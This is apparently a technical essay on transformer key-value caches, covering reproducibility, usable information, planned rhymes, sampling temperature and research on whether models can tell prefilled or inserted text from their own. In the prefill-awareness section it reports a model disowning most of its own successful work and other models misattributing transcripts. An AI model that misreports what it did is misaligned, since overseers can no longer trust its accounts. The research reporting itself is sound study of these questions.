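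Reusing the cache often changed the text. In llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models, Qwen2.5-7B's output diverged at some point in 37.4% of tasks with 16-bit weights, 59.5% with 8-bit, 82.5% with 4-bit and 77.1% with 3-bit, averaged over ten task orders. In vLLM, the outputs of two models with 16-bit weights diverged in 62.5% and 53.8% of tasks, so vLLM's statement that reuse doesn't change outputs holds only up to rounding.

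The measurements suggest that quantized weights increase divergence more by enlarging numerical differences than by producing more near-ties. Near-ties were about 1.2 times as common with 3-bit weights as with 16-bit weights, but reuse changed the gap between the top two candidates 4.9 times as much. *Same Request, Different Answer* also reports that divergence fell to 33.4% when the 4-bit weights were expanded into a 16-bit file and run with the ordinary 16-bit kernels. Most of the increase therefore came from how llama.cpp calculates with quantized weights, not from the rounded weights themselves. On the GPU in this study, llama.cpp uses one kernel for up to eight tokens and another for longer inputs, and both round the activations to 8 bits first. Other programs may behave differently. The cache stayed at 16 bits throughout, so the figures don't cover quantized caches. Chodavarapu and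 Xu leave the combined effect of cache quantization and execution order to future work.

A server's earlier requests can affect its results too. By default, llama.cpp also stores whole earlier conversations and looks for a similar one when a new request arrives. Repeating the same 80 tasks on the same server changed the results of 31 with this store switched on and only one with it off. Restoring the cache to a known state before each run removed all variation within each procedure, but reusing the cache and recomputing it still gave different results on 2 of 100 mathematics problems with 16-bit weights and 60 of 100 with 3-bit weights.

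Across 1,300 comparisons on mathematics problems, 20 answers changed between right and wrong. The reused cache gave the right answer in 13 of these and the wrong one in 7, a split compatible with chance. This agrees with Lorup's result and does not support the systematic advantage for cached runs that Chodavarapu and Xu found.

### Batch-invariant kernels

A kernel is batch-invariant if a request gets bit-identical results whatever other requests the server processes with it. It must add up each request's numbers in the same order at every batch size. Thinking Machines Lab proposed batch-invariant kernels for normalization, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations that contain long sums. According to course slides from UNC Charlotte, the lab's test produced 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs with ordinary kernels, and 1,000 identical outputs with the new ones. SGLang and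 vLLM have adopted the approach as an option.

The kernels are slower because they give up the splitting that keeps all cores busy. Gond and colleagues found that the lab's matrix multiplication was 63% slower than the standard library at its best. In SGLang, 11 simultaneous requests ran at 931 tokens per second in normal mode. When one of the 11 required reproducible output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to 415 tokens per second. Their alternative generates text with the fast kernels, rechecks it in fixed-size blocks, and goes back to the last matching token whenever the recheck gives a different result.

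For a rebuilt cache to match a live one, a token must also get the same result when processed alone in a decoding step as when processed with thousands of others in prefill. SGLang's reproducible mode offers this consistency with two of its three attention implementations, according to *Same Request, Different Answer*. vLLM's batch-invariant mode is meant to give the same output regardless of batching, but when Lorup ran ten prompts through a beta version, both alone and in pairs, only seven gave the same tokens both ways.

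Batch invariance on one type of GPU doesn't guarantee the same results on another. Cooper and colleagues wrote matrix multiplication kernels whose order of operations depends only on the dimensions of the matrices, and got bit-identical results on three generations of GPU in all seven test cases. But the kernels use separate settings for small decoding batches and for prefill, so the two phases can still round differently.

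Higher precision makes differences rarer, even if the order of additions still varies. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and doing all calculations in FP32. With this method, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged, and memory use was 34% lower than with FP32 throughout.

### The execution path as a third input

These results are consistent with the bit-identical reconstruction by Qasim and colleagues, which repeated the original operations in the same order. In finite precision, the cache is a function of the tokens, the weights and the execution path. Someone who knows only the tokens and the weights is left with a little uncertainty about the cache, but no more than about the path:

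$$H(\text{cache} \mid \text{tokens}, \text{weights}) \le H(\text{path} \mid \text{tokens}, \text{weights}).$$

If only the batch size varies, from 1 to 64 at each decoding step, the path contributes at most 6 bits per token, while a token's cache entries in Gemma 3 4B occupy more than 1.1 million bits. The path's actual contribution would be lower, since many batch sizes share a kernel and the load on a server changes gradually. If a mixture-of-experts model limits how many tokens each expert can process, the path must also include the other users' tokens, and the bound becomes much looser.

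The numerical difference between a live cache and a rebuilt one can therefore carry information about how the hardware processed the text. It might reveal whether the tokens went through in one pass or one by one, or roughly how large the batches were. It adds nothing about the content of the earlier computation, such as which other words were nearly as probable, because a rerun would recover that up to rounding.

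Whether a model can read even this much is an open question. Lorup's swaps show that the residue can change what a model writes, but not that the model can report on its cache. None of the experiments described here tested whether a model can tell a live cache from a rebuilt one. Such a test would present the same text many times, with one cache or the other, and ask the model which it had. The task looks difficult because a model can't recognize that a stored number is off by 1% unless it can work out the correct value, and its own arithmetic has errors of a similar size. A kernel might still leave a regular pattern that a model could be trained to detect. But in Lorup's 12 exact matches, feeding the tokens in one at a time left the same pattern as generating them, which limits what the model would learn from detecting it.

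## What the cache provides that the text alone does not

The cache adds no information to the text and the weights, apart from traces of rounding. A model without it would still do much worse at each new token, because the cache holds the results of a great deal of computation and a new token gets only one pass through the layers.

### Information that an observer can use

The conditional entropy used in the proof comes from Shannon's information theory, which ignores how much computation it takes to extract information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages. By Shannon's measure, these carry a lot of information about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but someone who can't break the cipher learns almost nothing from them.

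Xu and colleagues therefore start from a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction methods that a particular observer is able to use. They measure how uncertain that observer remains about $Y$ after seeing $X$:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right]$$

Here $f[x](y)$ is the probability that method $f$ assigns to the correct answer $y$ given $x$, and taking the infimum means using the best available method. Usable information, $I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y)$, is the amount by which seeing $X$ reduces the observer's uncertainty about $Y$. It equals $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$, where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the uncertainty before seeing $X$.

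If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible method, this equals Shannon's measure.

A number and its prime factors show the difference. Suppose someone picks one of the eight primes from 53 to 83 at random, multiplies it by a prime above 100 and writes down the product, 7,313. The observer has to name the smaller prime. With eight equally likely answers, 3 bits are missing at the start. The product has only one factorization, so it contains all 3 bits. How many of them the observer can use depends on how many trial divisions the observer can make:

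| What the observer sees | Trial divisions allowed | Bits still missing | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,313 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 7,313 | 1 | 2.46 | 0.54 |
| 7,313 | 3 | 1.45 | 1.55 |
| 7,313 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| 71 × 103 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The Shannon information is 3 bits in every row. Writing out the factors only saves the observer the work of finding them. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the general point that a computed feature creates no new information and can only make existing information more usable. This is compatible with the data processing inequality, the theorem that computing on data can't increase its Shannon information about anything else. Stored work can also mislead. According to *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), usable information can be negative in a single case, meaning the observer would have predicted better without the input. This happens to an observer who trusts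 a wrong factorization.

To apply this to the cache, one has to ask what it adds for an observer who already has the text. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of the measure for such questions. For the cache it is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(\text{cache} \to Y \mid \text{text}) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \text{text}) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \text{text}, \text{cache}).$$

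The information that the cache adds to the text is zero for an observer with the weights and unlimited time. It can be large if $\mathcal{V}$ contains only what a model can compute at one new position in one pass. Gemma 3 4B runs its 34 layers at 1,000 positions to build the cache for a text of 1,000 tokens, and a new token adds only one more position.

For example, suppose a text asks which of 40 listed numbers has the largest prime factor, and factoring one number takes most of the computation the model can do at one position. The model can factor each number at its own position, so at the last position it only has to compare 40 stored results. Without those results, it would have to do all the factoring at the last position. The question has to come before the list, because otherwise the causal mask keeps it from influencing the work done on the numbers, and the model may have stored something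 else about them.

### Which earlier results a later token can read

A layer computes its keys and values from the residual stream that enters it, so a later token can read an earlier token's result only in layers above the one that produced it. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, a later token has 31 layers in which to use a result from layer 3, but only nine for a result from layer 25.

Information that passes through the cache to a later token therefore also moves up a layer. If the model computes a result at one token, uses it to compute another at the next, and uses that one at a third, each result becomes readable one layer higher than the one before. Such a chain can have at most 34 steps, however long the text is. The cache gives a later token more results to draw on, but doesn't allow a longer chain of dependent steps. To extend the chain, the model has to write an intermediate result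 down as a token, which then enters at the bottom layer.

The output of the top layer never enters the cache, so it reaches later positions only through the sampled token, which in Gemma 3 can carry at most 18 bits.

### Counting the routes between two states

An often repeated argument by janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models, starts from the number of ways in which an earlier state can influence a later one. Thebes, in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, summarizes it. Information moves up through the layers in the residual stream and across positions through keys and values, and it can make these moves in any order. From a stored entry to an attention step $n$ layers higher and $m$ positions later, the number of routes is

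$$\binom{m+n}{n} = \frac{(m+n)!}{m!\,n!}.$$

For one layer and two positions, information can take three routes. It can cross both positions and then go up, go up and then cross both, or cross one position, go up, and cross the other. A single attention step can cross several positions within a layer, so the routes differ in how much of the distance is covered at each layer. For 33 layers and 100 positions, the formula gives about $1.8 \times 10^{31}$ routes.

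Janus concludes that it is wrong to say that language models can't, in principle, introspect on their earlier internal states. The architecture allows a later token to read earlier states, although a single route would be enough to establish that. Janus accepts that how much models use this access is a separate question.

We learn little from the number of routes, because it depends only on $m$ and $n$ and would be the same for a model with random weights. The toy model from the proof shows why more routes need not mean more information. For the text "A B", B's state after two layers is 12.5, and 3.5 of this comes from A by two routes. B's position reads A in layer one, which contributes 1.5 to the final state, and again in layer two, which contributes 2. Both contributions are multiples of A's starting value, and the final state contains only their sum, so the second route adds no information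 about A. In a real model, different routes can transform the information in different ways, but their results must all fit into the same 2,560 numbers of the residual stream. The routes are also all equally deep, so adding more doesn't lengthen any chain of reasoning.

Janus also suggests that so much redundancy helps a model reconstruct its earlier states faithfully. That may be true, but showing it would take measurements. Several methods measure how strongly different routes contribute to a prediction. Ferrando and Voita's method, described in Ferrando (2024), keeps only the most important connections for each predicted token. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, trace a prediction backwards through attention and feed-forward parts and calculate how strongly any two components interact. These measurements can show which routes matter for the next word, but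 it would take separate tests to show whether the same routes contribute to a model's reports about itself.

### Whether feed-forward results are lost or repeated

When a transformer processes a token, it can read the keys and values of earlier tokens. Lunt (2025) is therefore wrong to claim in *My AI Predictions for 2027* that the model runs again after each token with its intermediate states "completely wiped". Lunt compares the model to a person who has to stop thinking every ten seconds, write down one word and then lose all memory of the problem.

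In the comments, the statistician Radford Neal objected, and Lunt defended a narrower claim about the feed-forward layers. Each of these layers expands a vector into a much wider set of hidden units, then compresses them back to the width of the residual stream. GPT-3 has 49,152 hidden units per layer, four times the width of its stream. Lunt imagined a huge future model that works out a cure for cancer inside one feed-forward layer while it reads "the cure for cancer". The cure doesn't seem relevant to the next word, so it never reaches the layer's output, and the model has to work it out again when it reads "is".

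Neal replied that attention can carry forward the outputs of earlier feed-forward parts. He agreed that later tokens can't read the hidden units themselves, but argued that no information is lost because the hidden units are a deterministic function of the layer's input. He added that a feed-forward part is so shallow that the model can repeat the work if it needs to. Lunt answered that the complaint was about repeated computation, not true loss of information.

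By the end, they disagreed mainly about how much the repetition matters. Neal's argument also needs a small correction, because the cache doesn't contain the exact input to a feed-forward part. In layer 20, for example, this part works on the residual stream after attention has added its output. The cached entries for layer 20 come from the stream before that addition, and those for layer 21 come from the stream after the feed-forward part has added its output. To recover the hidden units at a later position, the model would have to repeat the attention step as well as the feed-forward computation, and it may not have the capacity for both alongside its other work. Discarding the hidden units can therefore reduce usable information even though it removes no Shannon information.

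Training should push a model to pass on information that is usually useful for later tokens. The information most likely to be lost is a weak guess that only becomes relevant later. In Lunt's more realistic example, a layer computes weak evidence that a text is about politics but leaves it out of its output, and then the next token turns out to be "Trump".

### A planned rhyme

Studies of rhyming poetry provide evidence that models store useful results that do not appear in the text. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. In the earlier study, Claude received the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

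The Anthropic team found internal features for "rabbit" and another candidate, "habit", at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude instead tended to write lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The whole line changed, including the words before the rhyme, so the planned ending had influenced the words leading up to it. When the team inserted a planned word in a sample of 25 poems, Claude ended the line with that word in 70% of cases. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined, either because the method missed some or because Claude doesn't always plan.

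Maar and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They computed the average difference between a model's activations on first lines with one rhyme and on first lines with another, then added it to the residual stream at one token near the end of the first line. In all 23 models, this moved the ending of the second line towards the new rhyme. Similar changes at the end of a question altered both the answer and the "a" or "an" before it.

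An effect of this kind could come from the words themselves, since a different first word can lead to a different ending. For Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues compared runs with the same words up to the middle of the second line. In one couplet, the first line ended in "brick" and the second began "And stood for years, enduring". The model normally preferred to continue with "every trick", but after the change at the line break it preferred "sun and rain". Because the words were identical, the difference could reach the later position only through the stored keys and values.

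Maar and colleagues traced most of the effect to two attention heads in layers 30 and 31. Throughout the second line, these heads attend almost only to the last word of the first line and to the line break. The researchers took an otherwise normal run and replaced only these two heads' outputs at the current token with those from the altered run. This reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect in the four couplets they analysed. They leave open whether other models also rely on so few heads.

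The plan also leaves traces in the text. When Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word, it produced the original rhyme more often than chance. For example, "And stood for years, enduring every" suggests "trick". But these traces appear only as the model writes the line, whereas the cache holds the plan from the line break on. If the planned word is "rabbit" and a reader at the line break gives it a one in four chance, the reader lacks 2 bits of information about the plan that the model can read from its cache.

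### Planned words and reportable content

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a newer method that can identify such plans by word. For each layer, the lens calculates how a small change in the residual stream at one position would affect the model's final state there and at later positions, averaged over 1,000 prompts. From this average, it derives one direction for each vocabulary entry. If a state points strongly in the direction for "fight", the model is disposed to write "fight", though not necessarily next.

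Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the line "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and Claude wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped the "fight" component of the activation for "light" and left the rest unchanged, Claude wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight". This confirms in a later model that a planned word shapes the words before it. But the researchers made the swap at every position, so the result doesn't show that Claude read the plan from the end of the first line. The evidence for that kind of reading comes from the two heads in Gemma 2.

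Planned words belong to a small set of representations that the model also uses for multi-step reasoning and for answering questions about its own thoughts. This set accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. In one test, Claude had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers split each concept's representation into the part inside this set and the remainder, which made up about 93%, and replaced one part or the other with the matching part from a different concept. The new concept was among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they replaced the small part, and in 5% when they replaced the remainder. Much of what a model computes and stores may therefore be hard for it to report, even if that information is available at later tokens.

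What a model can report also depends on its task when it reads a passage. The researchers gave Claude one of two tasks, followed by the same passage. When asked which part of speech would come next, Claude answered correctly, and "adjective" or a related word appeared in the lens at three positions in the passage. When asked only to continue the passage, Claude wrote an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the lens.

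In the last few layers, the lens switches to showing the token that the model is about to write. So the top layer's output, which is not cached, may contain few intermediate results that are unavailable to later tokens. However, the lens detects only concepts that correspond to a single token.

The text and the weights determine the plan for "rabbit", as they do everything else in the cache. A person reading the poem can't see the plan at the line break, but someone with the weights and suitable tools can find it there by rerunning the model on the first line.

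## What the cache does not record about sampling, temperature and authorship

A model can store a plan for a line of verse, but a separate program picks each token, and the model receives only that token. The cache doesn't record how the program chose it, or whether a person typed it instead.

### One generation step

After the top layer, the model gives every vocabulary entry a score, called a logit. The sampling program divides the logits by a number $T$, the temperature, and turns the results into probabilities:

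$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of entry $i$. At $T = 1$ the program uses the model's own probabilities, and as $T$ approaches 0 it approaches greedy decoding, as *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) explains. Higher temperatures make improbable tokens more likely.

The program then draws a random number $r$ between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose share of that range contains it. Suppose a user asks for a food, and the only candidates are "rice", "soup" and "cake", with logits 2, 1 and 0:

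| Temperature | rice | soup | cake | Token if $r = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | rice |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | soup |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | soup |

*Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) treats sampling as a deterministic function of the probabilities and one random number per step. If the weights and temperature are fixed, the prompt and the list of random numbers therefore determine the whole text.

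The model's next step takes in the token "soup" and nothing else from the sampling program. If $C_t$ is the cache after token $t$, $w_{t+1}$ the next token and $F$ the pass through the layers with fixed weights, then

$$C_{t+1} = F(C_t, w_{t+1}).$$

Neither $T$ nor $r$ appears in this formula, so someone who has the tokens and the weights learns nothing more about $T$ or $r$ from the cache.

The token gives a little information about the random number. Someone who knows that the temperature was 1 can conclude from "soup" only that $r$ was between 0.665 and 0.910. This inference also depends on the sampling method. Another method adds a separate random number, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to each logit and picks the token with the largest sum. Each token's probability is the same under both methods.

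Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, use this method to separate the model's deterministic computation from the noise. From a finished text, they can infer only a range of noise values that would have produced it, with a probability for each. A program that needs the actual values has to save them when it generates the text. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes how a program can store this noise and reuse it with a changed prompt.

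### The same text, sampled or typed

Some services let developers write the beginning of the model's answer. Researchers call this prefilling, but "prefill" also names the phase in which the hardware processes many tokens in one pass.

Suppose the program samples "soup" in one run, and in a second run a developer types "soup" at the same place in the answer. The function $F$ receives the same cache and the same token both times, so in exact arithmetic the two new caches are identical. Every later probability is also identical, including the probability that the model answers yes when asked whether it chose the word. Comșa and Shanahan similarly point out that any model could take over another model's conversation history and continue as if it had taken part.

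Two runs must have the same tokens to produce the same cache, and identical text can be split into different tokens. A model might produce "unable" as the two tokens "un" and "able", while the program that splits typed text uses a single token. Chat models also use special tokens to mark whose turn it is, so a word in the user's turn has a different prefix from the same word in the model's answer. However, whoever controls the program can put any text in either turn. An operator could also state the temperature in the instructions, where the model could read it like any other text.

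On real hardware, the rounding can still differ between typed text and text the model generated, because typed text usually goes through the model in one pass, while the model generates its own text one token at a time. But this difference is not a reliable sign of who wrote the text, since a server that has discarded a conversation's cache will also rebuild the model's earlier answers in one pass.

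### Surprise as evidence of authorship

A model can still detect a word that doesn't fit. Just before each token, it computes what is likely to come next, and later positions can read much of this prediction from the cache. If the actual token was improbable, that is evidence that someone else supplied it.

How strongly an unlikely word suggests that a person typed it depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose there are two candidate words, and one has a logit 7 lower than the other. At a temperature of 1, the program samples the less likely word 0.09% of the time. If a person would type it 3% of the time, and the person and the program were equally likely beforehand to be the author, the odds are about 33 to 1 that a person typed it. At a temperature of 2, the program samples the same word 2.9% of the time, and the odds are about even. A model that doesn't know its temperature therefore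 can't tell from one unlikely word whether a person typed it or the program sampled it at a high temperature.

Models seem to track how surprising their input is. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports activation patterns in Llama 3.1 70B that vary with the surprise of the latest token, $S = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model had given it. Pushing the activations towards the high-surprise pattern made the model spread its next prediction over more tokens. Pushing them towards low surprise had the opposite effect.

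The entropy $H$ of a prediction is the average surprise to expect if the program samples at a temperature of 1. Over a long text sampled that way, the actual surprise $S$ minus $H$ averages about zero. The average is negative at a lower temperature and positive at a higher one. It is also positive when an author chooses words to which the model gives low probability.

G. and Lindsey also had five chat models read one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Each model's predictions were most confident (had the lowest average entropy) when it read its own answers. This reduction in entropy was close to zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 nats (roughly 0.14 to 0.6 bits) per token for those with about 70 billion. The version of Llama 3.1 70B without chat training showed no such reduction.

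The program supplied all the answers as finished text, including each model's own. The models were therefore responding to text typical of themselves, which doesn't require any trace of having generated it.

### Estimating the temperature from a text

A long text contains good evidence of its temperature. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) derives the best estimate for someone who has the tokens and the logits at every step. It is the temperature at which the logits of the chosen tokens add up to the total that the model's probabilities would predict:

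$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} u^{(i)}_{\text{chosen}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\left[u^{(i)} \mid T\right]$$

If every step had the logits 2, 1 and 0 from the food example, the logits of the chosen tokens in a 100-token text would add up to about 158 at a temperature of 1 and about 132 at a temperature of 2. These totals typically vary by about 7 by chance, so they are easy to tell apart. For a 12-token sentence, the totals would be about 18.9 and 15.8 and would typically vary by more than 2, so a single sentence is weak evidence of the temperature.

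Anyone with the weights can make this estimate, because rerunning the model over the text gives the logits. People without the weights can also detect a change of temperature by comparing outputs statistically. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compared the responses of two small open models at various settings with their responses at a temperature of 0.5. Its proposed test detected the changes more reliably than two standard tests.

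### Asking a model for its temperature

Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 about its own temperature, which users can set between 0 and 2. The model usually denied having one when asked directly. They then told it that it had a temperature and asked whether the setting was high or low. In the examples they give, it correctly answered "relatively low" at 0.5, but at 1.5 it rambled and gave no clear answer.

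A third prompt worked better. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a short sentence about elephants, then judge the temperature from that sentence. At 0.5, Gemini wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered LOW. At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered HIGH. These are illustrative examples, and Comșa and Shanahan did not measure accuracy. They note that the model was sometimes wrong.

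"Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?" counts a model's correct report of its sampling temperature as a minimal form of introspection, because the temperature shaped the sentence the model wrote and that sentence led to the report. But this influence passes through words that anyone can read, so it falls short of self-access as defined here, which requires an influence inside the network. The temperature also isn't a state of the network, since the sampling program applies it after the network has finished computing.

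Song and colleagues (ICML 2026) tested whether four models could report their own sampling temperature, at settings from 0 to 2. To separate style from temperature, they asked the models for either a "crazy" or a "factual" sentence. After writing a crazy sentence, the models generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was, and after a factual one they generally reported a low temperature. According to a summary in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a different model given the same prompt and text could also infer the temperature, and the model that had written the text was no more accurate.

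The model that wrote the text could in principle have done better by using its logits. An estimate from the logits takes the request into account, because a strange word can be quite probable after a request for a crazy sentence. The model that wrote the text also has the right logits for this calculation, while a different model has to use its own. The surprise signal that G. and Lindsey found suggests that some of the necessary information is present in the activations, and attention could average it over many positions. The models that Song and colleagues tested seem to have relied on style instead. Those tests used short texts and leave open whether training on longer ones could teach a model to use its logits.

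### Words placed in a model's mouth

Lindsey studied authorship with Claude models. The model is asked what word comes to mind when it reads a sentence, but the experimenter fills in a random word, such as "bread", as its answer. In the next turn, the experimenter asks whether the model meant to say that or it was an accident. Models typically answer that it was an accident, which is correct.

Lindsey then tried to make the model accept the word by adding a vector that represents it to the model's earlier activations. To get the vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it answered the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Adding this vector while the model reads the sentence might make it look as if the model had already been about to say "bread".

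The experiment used 50 pairs of a sentence and a word, and compared the matching vector with no vector and with the vector for an unrelated word. With the matching vector, Claude Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Adding the same vector only during the later question had no similar effect. The method worked best when the vector was added slightly more than halfway up the layers. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest effects, and many other models showed smaller ones. The scoring was somewhat generous, because it did not count a response as calling the word an accident if the model first accepted the word and then questioned it.

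Ordinary recomputation can explain why the models call the word an accident when nobody has changed their activations. The model could reread the sentence, work out what it would have said, and find that "bread" is an unlikely answer. It could also look up the prediction it stored earlier. The text and the weights determine that prediction, so both methods use the same information, and the answer alone doesn't show which one the model used. Neither method directly detects that the experimenter inserted the word. If the sampling program had drawn "bread" by a one-in-a-million chance, the cache would have been the same, and the model would have been just as likely to call the word an accident.

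The sentence, the word and the question are the same in every condition, so recomputation from the text alone can't explain why the matching vector changes the answer. The difference must come from the altered activations at the sentence, which reach the later answer through the cache. Lindsey concludes that some models check the word against their earlier "intentions", and suggests that certain attention heads could do this by matching a query for the actual word with keys that represent the intended one.

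It is harder to show that the model reads a finished intention. The vector might make the sentence seem related to bread, and the model could then work out afresh at later positions that "bread" is a reasonable answer. Lindsey acknowledges many possibilities between starting again from the raw words and reading a finished prediction. The vector enters about halfway through the model's layers and leaves the stored entries below that point unchanged, so a check that used only those entries would still reject the word.

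### Replacing the stored question

G. and Lindsey tested a similar idea in Llama 3.1 70B without adding a concept vector. They used pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens. One prompt left the topic open, for example "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and the other asked the model to describe haggis. They told the model to answer and then report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer.

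The model tended to detect when "Haggis is" had been prefilled after the open prompt. Across five topics, it gave the verdict "prefilled" with a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. Replacing the keys and values at the user's tokens with those from the prompt that asked for the specific topic lowered this probability to below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. When the model had chosen its own topic, swapping in entries for a different one produced a false report of prefilling in all eight topics tested, although the swap had to come at the right moment.

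The replacement worked even after the model had finished its answer, too late to affect the entries for that answer. The model therefore makes the comparison late, when it is about to give its verdict. The surprise signal doesn't seem to be involved. When G. and Lindsey applied only the part of the change along the surprise and entropy patterns, the verdict stayed the same. When they applied the remaining part, it reproduced the full effect.

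They interpret the entries at the user's tokens as a stored intention to write about a topic, but those entries also represent the user's question. After the replacement, the cache fits a conversation in which the user asked about haggis, so "Haggis is" is a natural start to the answer. The experiment shows that the verdict depends on a comparison between the answer and stored entries at the prompt, but it doesn't distinguish a plan for the answer from the question itself.

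### How well current models detect prefilled text

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested how well models detect inserted text when their activations are left unaltered. They started with 1,527 harmless choices, such as indie versus blockbuster games, and kept those where a model gave the same answer across seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for one of the options into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn, and asked the model whether it had written all of its side of the conversation.

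When the inserted text contained an argument against its usual choice, Claude Opus 4.5 detected the insertion in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was inserted. It never wrongly flagged untouched text. The average of its accuracy on altered text and its accuracy on untouched text was 55% to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The highest possible accuracy depends on how different the two authors are. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the model writes text $x$, $q(x)$ the probability that the other author supplies it, and both are equally likely to be the author, an ideal judge is right with probability

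$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_x \max\big(p(x), q(x)\big).$$

If the imitation is perfect, $p$ and $q$ are equal and an ideal judge would be right 50% of the time, however closely it examines the cache. If a model would choose indie games 95% of the time and the inserted choice was always blockbuster games, an ideal judge would be right 97.5% of the time. Opus 4.5 probably left much of the available evidence unused, at least when it had to answer without reasoning first. With the most helpful instructions, it detected 95% of the changes to its reasoning, but warning models about possible insertions also increased their false alarms.

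Detection depended on properties of the text. Anthropic's models were much more likely to detect inserted reasoning when another model had reworded it, and explicit detection was less likely when the text imitated a model's own responses. Models often went back to their usual choice without reporting anything wrong. In 32% to 40% of trials, Opus 4.5 either detected the inserted text without resisting it or resisted it without detecting it. When the inserted text was the start of its answer, it flagged the text but went along with it in 28% of trials.

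More realistic transcripts gave less consistent results. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of transcripts in which the assistant had seriously misbehaved, but Wang and colleagues had no such transcripts written by Opus 4.5, so they could not measure how often it would wrongly disown its own. On software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything, including most of its own successful work, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim successful work than failed work. In one case, the testing software had added hidden formatting tags to messages from GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a clue, and removing them changed how often it disowned the messages.

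Wang and colleagues also replaced single assistant turns in existing conversations and tested 14 models on 2,772 items. Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.80, meaning it rated a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. The original turns came from public datasets, so the tested models hadn't written those either. The score therefore reflects how well a turn fits its surroundings more than whether a model recognizes its own work. When the models were simply told to continue the conversation, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever remarked on a replaced turn, and they rarely did so.

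## Caches that the current text cannot reproduce

A program can delete part of a text but keep the cache entries computed from it, copy entries from another run, or train entries directly. The cache may then contain information that the visible text and the weights don't determine, and the model can use that information in its answers. These methods differ from concept injection, which adds a vector to the model's activations.

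### Entries that outlast the deleted text

In the toy model, B's state after layer one is 7 in the text "A B". If a program removes A but keeps B's entry, the state stays at 7, whereas running B alone gives 4 + 4 = 8. The difference carries over to the next token, C:

| | B after layer one | C after layer one | C after layer two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A still present | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| A deleted, B's entry kept | 7 | 11 | 20 |
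| A deleted, B recomputed | 8 | 11 | 20.5 |

The leftover 7 identifies the deleted token as A, because B's state would be 7, 8, 9 or 10 after A, B, C or D, respectively. If all four were equally likely, the leftover entry holds 2 bits of information about the deleted text that the remaining text lacks. The conditional entropy of the cache, given the remaining tokens and the weights, is therefore no longer zero.

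Programs delete entries mainly to save memory. *MomentKV* (2026) describes two common methods. Cache eviction scores each entry and permanently removes the lowest-scoring ones, while sliding-window methods keep only the entries for the first few tokens and the most recent ones. The transcript may still show the whole text, so rerunning it would give the model entries that had been deleted. Qasim and colleagues compared five such methods with a full cache, and only 5% to 28% of the generated tokens matched. This is a strict measure, because one different token can change all the tokens after it.

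A cache is easier to reproduce when the sliding window is built into the model, as in Gemma 3, because the full text still determines every entry. But recomputing the cache from only the last 1,024 tokens gives different entries, because information can move up to 1,023 positions at each layer. In a model with 34 sliding-window layers and no global-attention layers, the state entering the top layer can depend on a token 33 × 1,023 = 33,759 positions back.

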